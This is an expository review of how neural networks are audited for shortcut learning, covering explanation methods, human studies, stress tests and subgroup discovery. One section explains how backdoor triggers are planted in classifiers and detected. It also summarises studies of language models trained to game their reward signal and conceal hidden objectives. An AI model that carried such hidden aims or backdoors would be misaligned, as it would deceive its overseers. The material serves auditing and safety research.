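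These explanations located the coughs with an average AUC of 0.92, where guessing would give 0.5. People easily recognise a cough once they know where to listen, so an auditor who played the highlighted moments would have a good chance of working out the shortcut. However, the figure comes from recordings that contained coughs and does not include a false alarm rate. In the one example that Bolaños and colleagues show for both networks, the explanation for the network trained on clean recordings also gave the cough some weight. They think this was correct, because that network's training data probably contained very few coughs and the sound may have slightly disturbed its output.

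The study also checks the deletion tests that many researchers use when they don't know the right answer. When a network had to count the kicks in recordings of drum hits, SHAP ranked as the best method in a deletion test but the worst in a comparison with the actual positions of the kicks.

Counterfactual images can expose a planted flaw without anyone interpreting a heat map. *DeCoDEx* (2024) placed a black dot in the centre of chest X-rays, mostly those showing fluid around the lungs. In a separate experiment, it used X-rays with real support devices, which also appeared mostly in images showing fluid. When an ordinary program altered X-rays to change the network's diagnosis, it mainly changed the dot or the device. *DeCoDEx* adds a detector that steers the changes away from such objects and towards signs of disease. This helps people study the disease, but an auditor looking for shortcuts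 would be better off without the detector.

### Finding the affected images and repairing the network

Delzer and Bender tested whether SpRAy, which groups similar heat maps, could find the images affected by a shortcut, and whether developers could then repair the network. Four of their five image collections had strengthened or artificial correlations, such as a bolder watermark on smiling faces or a different colour cast in tissue images from each hospital. The fifth consisted of ovarian follicles, whose size naturally correlates with their stage of growth.

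They made two versions of each of the first four collections, with only 1,000 images for training and validation. The rarest groups, such as smiling faces with a faint watermark, had eight training images and two validation images. The uncorrected networks scored very high on validation data. One tissue classifier was right on 99% of validation images but only 55.3% of images in a test set with equal-sized groups.

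SpRAy worked well when the shortcut was the brightness of a plain background. But it produced no usable group labels for four of the nine data sets, including both versions of a task in which a person's gender predicted hair colour. In one version of the watermark task, it identified 30 non-smiling faces as having a bold watermark, but only six did. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so the researchers plotted the results and marked the clusters by hand. They doubt that someone who didn't already know about the shortcut could have done the same.

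Some of these failures may have been discoveries of real shortcuts that arose by chance. SpRAy grouped together a few tissue images with a black bar across them, all of which happened to show healthy tissue. In the hair-colour task, it often grouped faces by background colour. Both features count as distractions in an experiment where the planted flaw is the only right answer.

The study then compared five repairs, four of which need group labels. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains the last layer on equal numbers from each group. Group DRO retrains the whole network with extra weight on the groups it handles worst. P-ClArC removes the direction that represents the shortcut from a layer's activations, and RR-ClArC retrains the network to be less sensitive to that direction.

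The fifth, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), does not need group labels. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) describes how a program alters each image until the network changes its prediction, and a teacher then judges whether the true class has changed too. For example, if the prediction changes to "smiling" after the program makes a watermark bolder, but the face still isn't smiling, CFKD adds the altered image to the training data with the label "not smiling".

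The table gives the average accuracy across groups, in percent. Where there are two figures, the first uses the true group labels and the second uses SpRAy's.

| Data | Before repair | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background brightness, two rare groups | 51.1 | 52.1 / 52.1 | 61.3 / 64.2 | 78.6 / 76.1 | 79.6 / 86.8 | 94.5 |
| Background brightness, one rare group | 68.1 | 73.9 / 68.8 | 77.1 / 76.8 | 85.2 / 76.2 | 92.4 / 90.4 | 91.5 |
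| Tissue, one rare group | 75.4 | 81.8 / 77.5 | 81.0 / 77.0 | 81.5 / 76.5 | 75.1 / 75.8 | 75.4 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 82.7 / 76.1 | 79.2 / 73.5 | 76.6 / 78.3 | 79.8 / 68.8 | 83.9 |

Repairs usually worked less well with SpRAy's labels than with the true labels. In the first row, however, RR-ClArC did seven points better with SpRAy's labels, although the two sets were almost identical. Delzer and Bender think the tiny validation groups are the most likely reason for such swings. A group with two images can only have a validation accuracy of 0%, 50% or 100%, which is a poor basis for choosing between dozens of settings.

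CFKD had the highest average on six of the nine data sets when the other methods had true labels, though it did not improve the tissue classifier in the table. Both researchers behind the comparison had also worked on CFKD, and they used a network trained on balanced data as the teacher in place of a human expert. DFR was at a disadvantage because it had to reuse training images, while its inventors recommend using new ones. The comparison gives stronger evidence that repairs depend on good labels and enough rare examples than it does that any one repair is generally best.

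### Searching for backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. To plant one, an experimenter adds the trigger, say a small green star, to some training images and labels them all as a chosen class. The trained network classifies ordinary images correctly but assigns almost any image with the star to that class. Heat maps of ordinary images won't reveal the star, because those images don't contain it.

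In *Neural Cleanse* (2019), Bolun Wang and colleagues introduced a way to search for a trigger without an image that contains it. For each class, a program looks for the smallest patch that makes the network assign ordinary images to that class. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the rest, the program flags the network, and the patch roughly shows what the trigger looks like. The method works best for small triggers with a fixed appearance, and could miss one that changes the style of the whole picture.

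Stephen Casper and colleagues used backdoors to test interpretability tools in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023). They planted 12 backdoors in an image classifier, using three kinds of trigger: patches, changes of style, and natural objects such as a fork. Sixteen feature attribution methods often failed to identify the trigger even on images that contained it. The researchers also tested seven methods that, like feature visualisation, generate images from the network itself, and asked people to identify the trigger from those images. An auditor can use these methods without an example of the trigger. A 2024 competition using the same benchmark produced a new record, but its organisers reported that helping people diagnose backdoors reliably was still difficult.

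Researchers now run similar tests on language models. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in the scoring system used to train it, and to conceal this aim. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong. Three found the hidden aim, using methods that included sparse autoencoders and searches of the training data. The fourth team did not find it, and could only send the model prompts and read its replies. Because the exercise used only one model, it could not measure a detection rate or a false alarm rate.

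*AuditBench* (2026) covers more cases, with 56 language models. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as undue deference to users, and does not disclose it when asked. An AI agent investigated the models with different sets of tools. It did best with tools that only query the model, and some tools that worked well on their own did not help the agent. Success also depended heavily on how the experimenters had planted the behaviour. Models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than those trained on example conversations.

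### How natural flaws differ

Experimenters usually plant one strong feature that they can describe. Natural shortcuts may be weaker. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, studied a public collection of skin images in which coloured patches appear in nearly half of the benign training images and none of the malignant ones. A ResNet-18 recognised 57% of malignant test images without a patch and 37% of those with a patch inserted. If the two sets show the same lesions, as their equal sizes suggest, the patch changed the prediction for at least a third of the cancers that the network would otherwise have detected. That is a dangerous flaw, but its spurious score could be as low as 0.35. Adebayo and colleagues would have classed a network with that score as neither flawed nor sound, so their results don't show how often an audit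 would detect the flaw.

A natural shortcut may also be harder to separate from the rest of what a network has learned. Le and colleagues found that some neurons in the ResNet-18 responded mostly to the patch, while others responded to either the patch or the lesion, depending on the image. When they disconnected the neurons most specific to the patch, accuracy on malignant images with a patch rose only from 37% to 40%.

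Planted tags and stripes also appear in a specific part of the image, which suits heat maps. Bender and colleagues note that feature attribution can miss a network's sensitivity to size, position or colour, and can't highlight something that is absent. A heat map of a follicle might look the same whether the network relied on the number of cell layers, as it should, or on the follicle's size.

Natural shortcuts can also occur several at a time. In *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, Hackstein and Bender (2025) consider a meaningless feature that each image has with probability one half. The chance that the n examples of a rare class either all have it or all lack it is 2¹⁻ⁿ. For eight examples this is 1 in 128, so about eight out of 1,000 such features would match the rare class perfectly by accident. Many of these will prove useless once images from the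 common class are considered, but a feature that is rare in that class, like a copyright tag, can remain a shortcut. Nobody chose these features, so there is no list of right answers for scoring an audit that looks for them.

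## Studies of people using explanations

Automatic scores can measure how well an explanation matches a network, but researchers have to test people to find out whether reading the explanation helps them judge the network better. Cardozo and colleagues found that explanations can contain evidence of a flaw that people don't notice.

These studies measure three outcomes and often confuse them. Trust is how much confidence people have in a model. Task accuracy is how often they make the right decision with its help. Flaw detection is whether they notice that the model is flawed. Suppose a doctor uses a pneumonia classifier that relies on a hospital's tag in the X-ray image. Heat maps might increase the doctor's trust, and diagnoses might improve because the classifier is usually right at that hospital, but the doctor might never notice that the classifier relies on the tag.

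### Trust

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust. If the relationship is linear, explainability accounts for only about 4% of the variation in trust. The studies ranged from interface design to data governance, so the average is rough, and it doesn't measure whether the models deserved the trust.

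*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) tested a model that predicts that Black men will fail the bar exam, which American lawyers must pass to practise, and that everyone else will pass. The model is right for 93.7% of candidates, but predicting a pass for everyone would be right for 94.8%.

Each of the 83 participants judged eight candidates. The first group saw each candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note about who had built the model. The second group also saw accuracy statistics, and the third saw those statistics plus charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates. All this information was correct, but none of it revealed the model's rule.

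The third group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other two. Its average trust score was 25.3, compared with 16.8 in the first group. In the first group, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, a larger share than in either of the other groups. Nobody worked out the full rule. Correll and colleagues had deliberately left out feature-importance scores, which would have exposed the rule. The experiment therefore shows that irrelevant detail can do harm, but not that all explanations mislead.

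More useful explanations can also make people too trusting. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) found that participants relied on an AI system too much partly because they understood it better and trusted it more. Higher trust did not necessarily help them decide when to follow its advice.

### Task accuracy

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, covers 13 studies of whether explanations affect clinicians' performance. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. Their effects on trust were also mixed, but some of the decreases were desirable because they occurred when the system's advice was wrong.

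Much of the benefit in these studies can come from the AI's prediction alone. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, another 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided and 87.7% with an AI's predictions. Adding SmoothGrad heat maps raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias.

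Two studies of melanoma diagnosis reached different conclusions about whether explanations designed to resemble a dermatologist's reasoning improve accuracy. Both measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), AI predictions raised clinicians' average from 66.2% to 72.3%, but adding explanations did not significantly increase it further. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), explanations raised the average for 76 dermatologists from 79.9% with predictions alone to 82.7%. This gain was statistically significant, though 20 of the dermatologists did worse with explanations and 22 did no better.

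Explanations may also help people without medical training. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* (2025) found that lay readers of radiology reports made more accurate final decisions when they had explanations.

### Spotting wrong predictions

Explanations might help an auditor notice when a particular prediction is wrong. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 lay people to decide whether a ResNet-34's labels were correct. Some checked labels on everyday photographs from ImageNet, and others checked labels on photographs of dog breeds. Everyone saw the image, the network's label and its confidence score.

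Most participants also saw one kind of explanation. Some saw a heat map from Grad-CAM or from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best support the predicted class. Others saw the three most similar training images from the predicted class. Another group saw a map of the most prominent object, which a separate program drew without using the classifier. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions.

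| Explanation | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Most prominent object | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar training images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, the map that ignored the classifier was about as useful as Grad-CAM, and similar training images were significantly better than both. On dog breeds, people were significantly less accurate with either Extremal Perturbation or the similar images than with no explanation.

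The test images help explain the poor results for dogs. The network had mislabelled two-thirds of them, including a third that the researchers had altered to fool it. Someone who rejected every label would have been right about 67% of the time, which is better than any group did on dog breeds. Explanations generally made people more willing to accept the network's labels, which lowers their accuracy when most of those labels are wrong.

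Nguyen and colleagues also estimated accuracy on unaltered images in their usual proportions. For ImageNet, a program that accepted labels above a confidence threshold was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the label and confidence score were right 84.8% of the time, and heat maps raised this to as much as 88.8%. For dogs, the program was right 81.1% of the time, and people did worse unless they saw similar training images, which raised their accuracy to 82.9%. Explanations can therefore help when a network is usually right and people know the subject well.

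In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 50 participants each. They compared Grad-CAM with three networks designed to be interpretable. BagNet adds up evidence from small regions of an image, ProtoPNet compares parts of the image with patches from training images, and ProtoTree arranges similar comparisons in a decision tree.

In one task, participants saw a predicted bird species with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four possible species and tried to choose the correct species, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The researchers hid the species' names so that participants had to rely on the explanations. The last column below covers only images that the network had classified correctly.

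| Method | Wrong predictions rejected | Right predictions rejected | Correct choice from four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 32.8% | 27.6% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 42.4% | 24.4% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 46.4% | 26.8% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 37.2% | 34.0% | 33.8% |

The first two columns show the detection rate and false alarm rate for individual predictions. With Grad-CAM, the two rates were about five percentage points apart, so a person's doubts said almost nothing about whether the network was wrong. People did much better when they could compare Grad-CAM's maps for four species, but only if the network was right. When it was wrong, they chose the correct species 26.4% of the time, about as often as by guessing.

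Participants still valued the explanations. On average, they would switch to a model without them only if it was at least 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9 points for high-risk ones.

Researchers often score heat maps automatically by how closely they match an object's location, and both research groups also checked whether people did better with higher-scoring maps. Kim and colleagues saw no meaningful relationship, and the highest correlation Nguyen and colleagues found was 0.22. These results don't show that deletion tests would predict people's performance equally badly, because deletion tests measure how faithful a heat map is to the network, not how well it matches an object's location.

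### Rejecting a flawed model

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether people can spot a shortcut and not just a wrong prediction. They asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some participants received a warning about possible spurious features.

Participants saw SmoothGrad heat maps, concept scores from TCAV, influential training images, or only the model's predictions. These are the median ratings:

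| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

No unwarned group rejected the flawed model. Unwarned users of SmoothGrad and TCAV gave the flawed model a median rating of 3 and the sound model a median of 4, so these methods may have raised some doubts, but 3 is only the middle of the scale. People who saw influential training images gave every model a median of 3.

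Among the warned groups, only TCAV users rejected the flawed model. They also rated the sound model a point lower than unwarned users did, so the warning may have made them more cautious in general. But caution can't explain the whole result, because warned participants without explanations gave the flawed model a 4. TCAV gives each concept its own score, so TCAV users may have known from the warning which score to check.

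### Clinicians and biased models

The largest of these tests with medical professionals is a randomised trial by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 2023. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They reviewed case descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

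Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. About half also saw heat maps. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. One of the researchers told Axios that another biased model diagnosed heart failure in overweight people, and that its heat maps highlighted body fat (*AI guardrails can fall short in health care*, 2023).

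Clinicians' accuracy without AI was 73.0%. The table shows how it changed, in percentage points.

| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased models, heat maps improved accuracy by an estimated 2.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. A modest benefit is therefore possible, but even a gain of 7.2 points would not make up for the 11.3 points lost.

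The clinicians had a better chance of spotting the problem than many auditors would, because these heat maps highlighted irrelevant parts of the body and the clinicians knew the anatomy. But the main outcome was diagnostic accuracy, so the result doesn't show how many clinicians noticed something odd. Some may have distrusted the model and still made the wrong diagnosis. An auditor would also have had more time and more cases to compare.

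### Training and presentation

Explanations might have helped more if the participants had known how to use them. About a quarter of the people in the study by Adebayo and colleagues were unfamiliar with machine learning, and Jabbour said that clinicians need to understand what an explanation is communicating. Nguyen and colleagues repeated their ImageNet test with 11 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning and computer vision. The five who used Grad-CAM heat maps were right 68.0% of the time, compared with 76.7% for the six who saw similar training images. The groups were tiny, but there is no sign that expertise made heat maps more useful.

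Practice doesn't make an uninformative explanation useful. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports experiments with 1,150 participants, some of whom studied a classifier's decisions with explanations and then tried to predict its decisions. They predicted less accurately with uninformative explanations than with none.

Another defence is that researchers displayed the explanations badly. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that HIVE sorted the training patches by class and hid their activation values, which misrepresents the way many of these networks work. Kim and colleagues had simplified the displays because the full versions overwhelmed people in pilot studies; ProtoTree, for example, had 511 decision points. The objection weakens the results for ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, but not for Grad-CAM.

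*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) provides the best evidence that presentation matters. It reports four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments using a model with either two or eight features. Some participants saw the exact weight the model gave to each feature, while others saw only its prediction. The models were simple linear formulas, so this explanation, unlike a heat map, was certain to be faithful.

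Seeing the weights of the two-feature model helped people predict its outputs, but did not make them better at following its predictions when doing so would have helped them. The test also included apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms, for which the model predicted prices that were much too high. People who saw the weights were less likely to correct these mistakes. A second experiment with lower prices gave much the same results.

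Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra information was distracting people from the unusual apartments. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimate before seeing the model, and those who saw the weights were better at correcting its mistakes than in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note that the apartments were unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared. The researchers could write that note because they already knew which apartments would cause problems.

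## Tests on altered and regrouped inputs

An auditor can test a network without explaining how it works, by choosing the inputs and checking the outputs. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls these evaluations stress tests. Some group existing test images to see whether accuracy is lower for certain patients or scanners. Others alter the images or replace them with new ones. Unlike an adversarial attack, none of them searches for the most damaging change to each input.

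### Accuracy within subgroups

High average accuracy can hide a poor result on a small group. Suppose a classifier is right on 9,500 of 10,000 test images, or 95%. If 500 of the images come from a portable scanner and the classifier is right on only 250 of them, its accuracy is 50% on those images and about 97.4% on the rest. Researchers who divide a test set this way often report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the lowest-scoring group, which is 50% here.

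Worst-group accuracy is unreliable when the groups are small. Suppose a classifier's true accuracy is 95% in each of 20 groups, and the test set has 50 images from each. Sampling error alone gives a 54% chance that at least one group will score 88% or lower.

The important groups may also be unlabeled. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines a chest X-ray classifier that detects pneumothorax, or air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat this with a chest drain, and 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set already had one. The classifier's AUC was 0.87 overall and 0.94 for cases with a drain, but 0.77 for cases without one, where the patient is untreated and in the most danger.

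A radiologist discovered this by reviewing the classifier's mistakes and noticing how many of the missed cases had no drain. The alternative is to list subgroups in advance and label them. When the researchers did this for a hip-fracture classifier, it detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of subtle ones. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues warn that such a list covers only the subgroups its author knows about, and that someone reviewing errors may overlook rare ones.

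Low accuracy in a subgroup doesn't prove that a classifier uses a shortcut, because the cases in that subgroup may be harder. Subtle fractures are harder to see, for example, and X-rays without a chest drain might show smaller pneumothoraces. Comparing the classifier's predictions on the same X-ray with and without the drain would show whether it relies on the drain.

### Corrupted and newly collected images

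ImageNet-C contains ImageNet validation photographs with corruptions, such as pixelation and blur, added at several strengths. ObjectNet contains new photographs of everyday objects in varied settings and positions, covering 113 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. D'Amour and colleagues tested 50 copies of ResNet-50 on both, along with 30 copies of BiT, a larger network first trained on a much bigger collection. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets and the ImageNet-C corruptions at full strength.

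| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Original ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| Pixelation | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

These scores are from 2020 and don't describe current networks. Even then, the larger network lost much less accuracy than ResNet-50 on most of the tests.

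Accuracy can fall even when the new images aren't meant to be difficult. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new photographs, following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could. Networks were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on these photographs, although their ranking hardly changed. *WILDS* (2021) gathers data sets with distribution shifts that arise in practice, such as photographs from wildlife cameras in new locations.

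### Edited backgrounds, textures and sentences

Researchers can narrow down why a network's accuracy falls on new photographs by editing one property of the images at a time. To test whether the network relies on backgrounds, they can cut out an object and paste it onto a different scene, but the cutting leaves unnatural edges that might confuse the network. In *Noise or Signal*, Kai Xiao and colleagues therefore compared two sets of pasted images, one with backgrounds from the object's own class and one with backgrounds from random classes. Both sets have unnatural edges, so a difference in accuracy between them suggests that the network relies on the background.

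In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested people and neural networks on images whose shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with the skin texture of an elephant. People nearly always classified the images by shape, while networks trained on ImageNet usually classified them by texture. Neither answer is wrong, but the choice shows which property a network relies on when it can't use both.

For text, researchers can change a single word. D'Amour and colleagues used language models that score how similar two sentences are. They compared "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and with "a man is walking", then subtracted the second score from the first. If the scores are 0.70 and 0.80, the difference is −0.10, which suggests the model associates doctors with men. Repeating this for many professions shows whether the differences correlate with the share of workers in each profession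 who are women.

*CheckList* (2020), by Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues, organises such edits into a list of required behaviours, much as programmers test software. For a model that predicts whether a review is positive, some tests are simple sentences with an obvious answer. Others change the input in a way that should not affect the score, such as replacing one person's name with another, or in a way that should move the score in a known direction, such as adding a complaint. A failed test identifies a specific fault, but passing every test provides no evidence about behaviour the list does not cover.

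### Removing one patch at a time

Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, look for shortcuts by removing parts of an image. Their transformers divide each image into 196 patches, called tokens. They leave out one patch at a time and record how far the network's confidence in the correct class falls. As with attention masking, they don't have to fill the gap with other pixels.

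The program then compares patches inside a box people have drawn around the object with patches outside it. One measure, M-TSI, is the largest fall in confidence from removing an outside patch divided by the largest fall from removing an inside one. If removing part of a watermark lowers confidence from 0.90 to 0.50, and removing the most influential patch of the object lowers it from 0.90 to 0.80, M-TSI is 0.40 divided by 0.10, or 4. A value above 1 means the most influential patch was outside the box. A second measure, A-TSI, uses averages instead of maximums.

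Kang and colleagues tested three networks with the same architecture but different training methods on ImageNet photographs that all three classified correctly. The average M-TSI was 0.64 for the network trained with ordinary supervision, and 0.35 and 0.68 for the two trained first on unlabelled images. In some photographs the most influential patches covered a watermark. In breast scans with high scores, the networks were influenced by tissue outside the breast.

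The paper also concludes that networks rely more on irrelevant features when images are misclassified, but this depends on the measure. On images that at least one of the three networks got wrong, average M-TSI rose for all three, which supports the conclusion, but A-TSI fell for two.

M-TSI also tends to be higher for small objects. Kang and colleagues take this as a sign that it detects shortcuts better in those images, but it may partly be because more patches lie outside a small object. If an object covers 10 patches, the largest of the 186 outside values will probably exceed the largest of the 10 inside values even when the influences are random. Removing one patch at a time can also miss a shortcut, because a watermark that covers several patches may still affect the prediction when one is gone. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not checked their scores against known shortcuts.

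### Networks with equal scores and different failures

D'Amour and colleagues tested 50 copies of ResNet-50 that were trained with the same code and data and differed only in the random numbers used in training. The copies had almost identical accuracy on ordinary photographs, but the standard deviation of their accuracy was more than 20 times as large on pixelated ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs also only weakly predicted its accuracy on the corrupted images. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently on other inputs.

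"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" uses a model of an epidemic to show how two versions of a model can fit the same data but make different predictions. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is how long a person stays infectious. The daily rate is 0.2 both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 days and when β = 0.7 and D = 2 days. Both versions fit the early data equally well, but the first predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, while the second predicts less than 5%. More data from the early period would not settle which is right.

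A network may rely on a shortcut because the best possible score requires it or because the training procedure is underspecified. If doctors draw ink marks around suspicious moles, and the marks contain information that the photographs otherwise lack, a network needs the marks to get the best score, so retraining won't help. When the procedure is underspecified, some of the networks it produces may avoid the shortcut without losing any accuracy on the ordinary test.

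D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network to detect diabetic eye disease and tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies' AUCs varied more on these images than on the standard test set. Ten copies of a skin-condition classifier also varied more on some skin types than overall. The researchers shuffled the skin-type labels to see how much of the variation could be due to chance. Chance could explain the variation in most of the groups they checked, but less easily in skin type IV (p = 0.03).

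D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 copies of the language model BERT, using different random numbers for each. On the ordinary test of sentence similarity, the correlation between a copy's scores and people's scores ranged only from 0.87 to 0.90. But the correlation between a copy's gender associations for professions and the real share of women in those professions ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

Underspecification explains only part of the failures on corrupted photographs. Pixelation lowered ResNet-50's average accuracy by 56 points, while the standard deviation between copies was 2.4 points, so most of the drop was common to all the copies. Even so, an auditor should test the exact copy that a hospital will use. Developers can use a stress test to choose the best of several copies, but they then need a different test to estimate how well that copy will perform.

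### Searching for unknown subgroups

Automated discovery is meant to remove the need for somebody to think of a drain, a blur or a gendered word before testing for it. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines the target as a group of examples that are as similar as possible and whose average loss exceeds the overall average by at least a chosen amount ε. Without the similarity requirement, a program could collect all the classifier's mistakes into one useless group.

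Oakden-Rayner and colleagues clustered images by their activations in the network's last layers and compared the clusters with the highest and lowest error rates. For pneumothorax, 84% of the images in the low-error cluster had a chest drain, compared with 17% in the high-error cluster, so a person comparing the two would have had a good chance of noticing the difference. The method failed on X-rays of bones and joints, where metal hardware made abnormal images much easier to classify but was about equally common in both clusters.

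Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, applied a newer method to a network that detects enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. The method divided 22,281 test images into 15 groups, and the network's accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across them. Across groups based on recorded information such as age, sex and camera angle, accuracy ranged only from 80% to 94%. Bissoto and colleagues conclude that finding groups automatically exposes larger gaps than the usual analysis.

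The most extreme group, with 61% accuracy, is weak evidence for this. The clustering used the network's predictions as well as image features, and this group consisted almost entirely of images that the network had labelled as enlarged hearts. Given the network's overall sensitivity (47%), specificity (94%) and accuracy (87%), only about 60% of its positive predictions were right. Any large batch of positive predictions would therefore have had about the same accuracy, even if the patients had nothing else in common.

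Other groups are more informative. One contained many images with pacemakers and had an accuracy of 76%. Two groups both featured support devices, such as tubes, but the network detected 39% of enlarged hearts in one and 15% in the other. None of the more than 80 attributes recorded in the data set accounted for this difference, and the researchers' descriptions of seven of the 15 groups include the word "unknown". *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) reports that a classifier was only 5% accurate on a group of 738 images that the recorded information had not revealed.

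Clustering can also miss a failing group. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training tends to make networks insensitive to irrelevant differences in how images were taken, so their activations may not separate images by those differences. Bissoto and colleagues partly avoid this problem by taking image features from a different model.

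In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) trained networks on artificial images to fail on known subgroups, then measured how often discovery methods found those subgroups. Success depended on how many such subgroups a network had and which features defined them, so a method that finds one planted weakness may miss others.

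Even when a program finds a real group, people can misunderstand it. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), users who saw the same group formed different ideas about what was wrong. When a description fitted most of the images in a group, the model still did not necessarily do badly on other images that fitted it. If a group of misclassified X-rays mostly shows pacemakers, the auditor still needs to test the classifier on new X-rays with pacemakers.

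### Natural shortcuts in ImageNet

Another way to search is to start with the features a network uses and have people decide which are spurious. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) did this with a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial perturbations, because neurons in such networks tend to respond to things people can recognise. For each of 232 ImageNet classes, Singla and Feizi selected the five neurons in the second-to-last layer that contributed most to the class score on average. A neuron's contribution is its activation multiplied by the weight connecting it to the class.

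Five online workers then viewed the images that most activated each neuron, along with heat maps and versions of the images that exaggerated the feature. They judged whether the neuron responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. A majority judged 160 of the 1,160 neuron-and-class pairs to be spurious, across 93 classes. In a second study, workers confirmed for 95% of the spurious pairs that the heat maps highlighted the same feature across a larger set of 65 images. The auditors could therefore collect many examples of a feature after inspecting only a few.

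Singla and Feizi added noise to the highlighted regions to test whether other networks used these features. An ordinary ResNet-50 recognised 95.4% of drakes (male ducks). Noise on spurious regions, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while noise on parts of the bird lowered it by at most 4.6. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious feature lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some feature of the object. All five neurons for space bars were spurious, and the class was also among the three with the highest M-TSI for all three of Kang and colleagues' networks.

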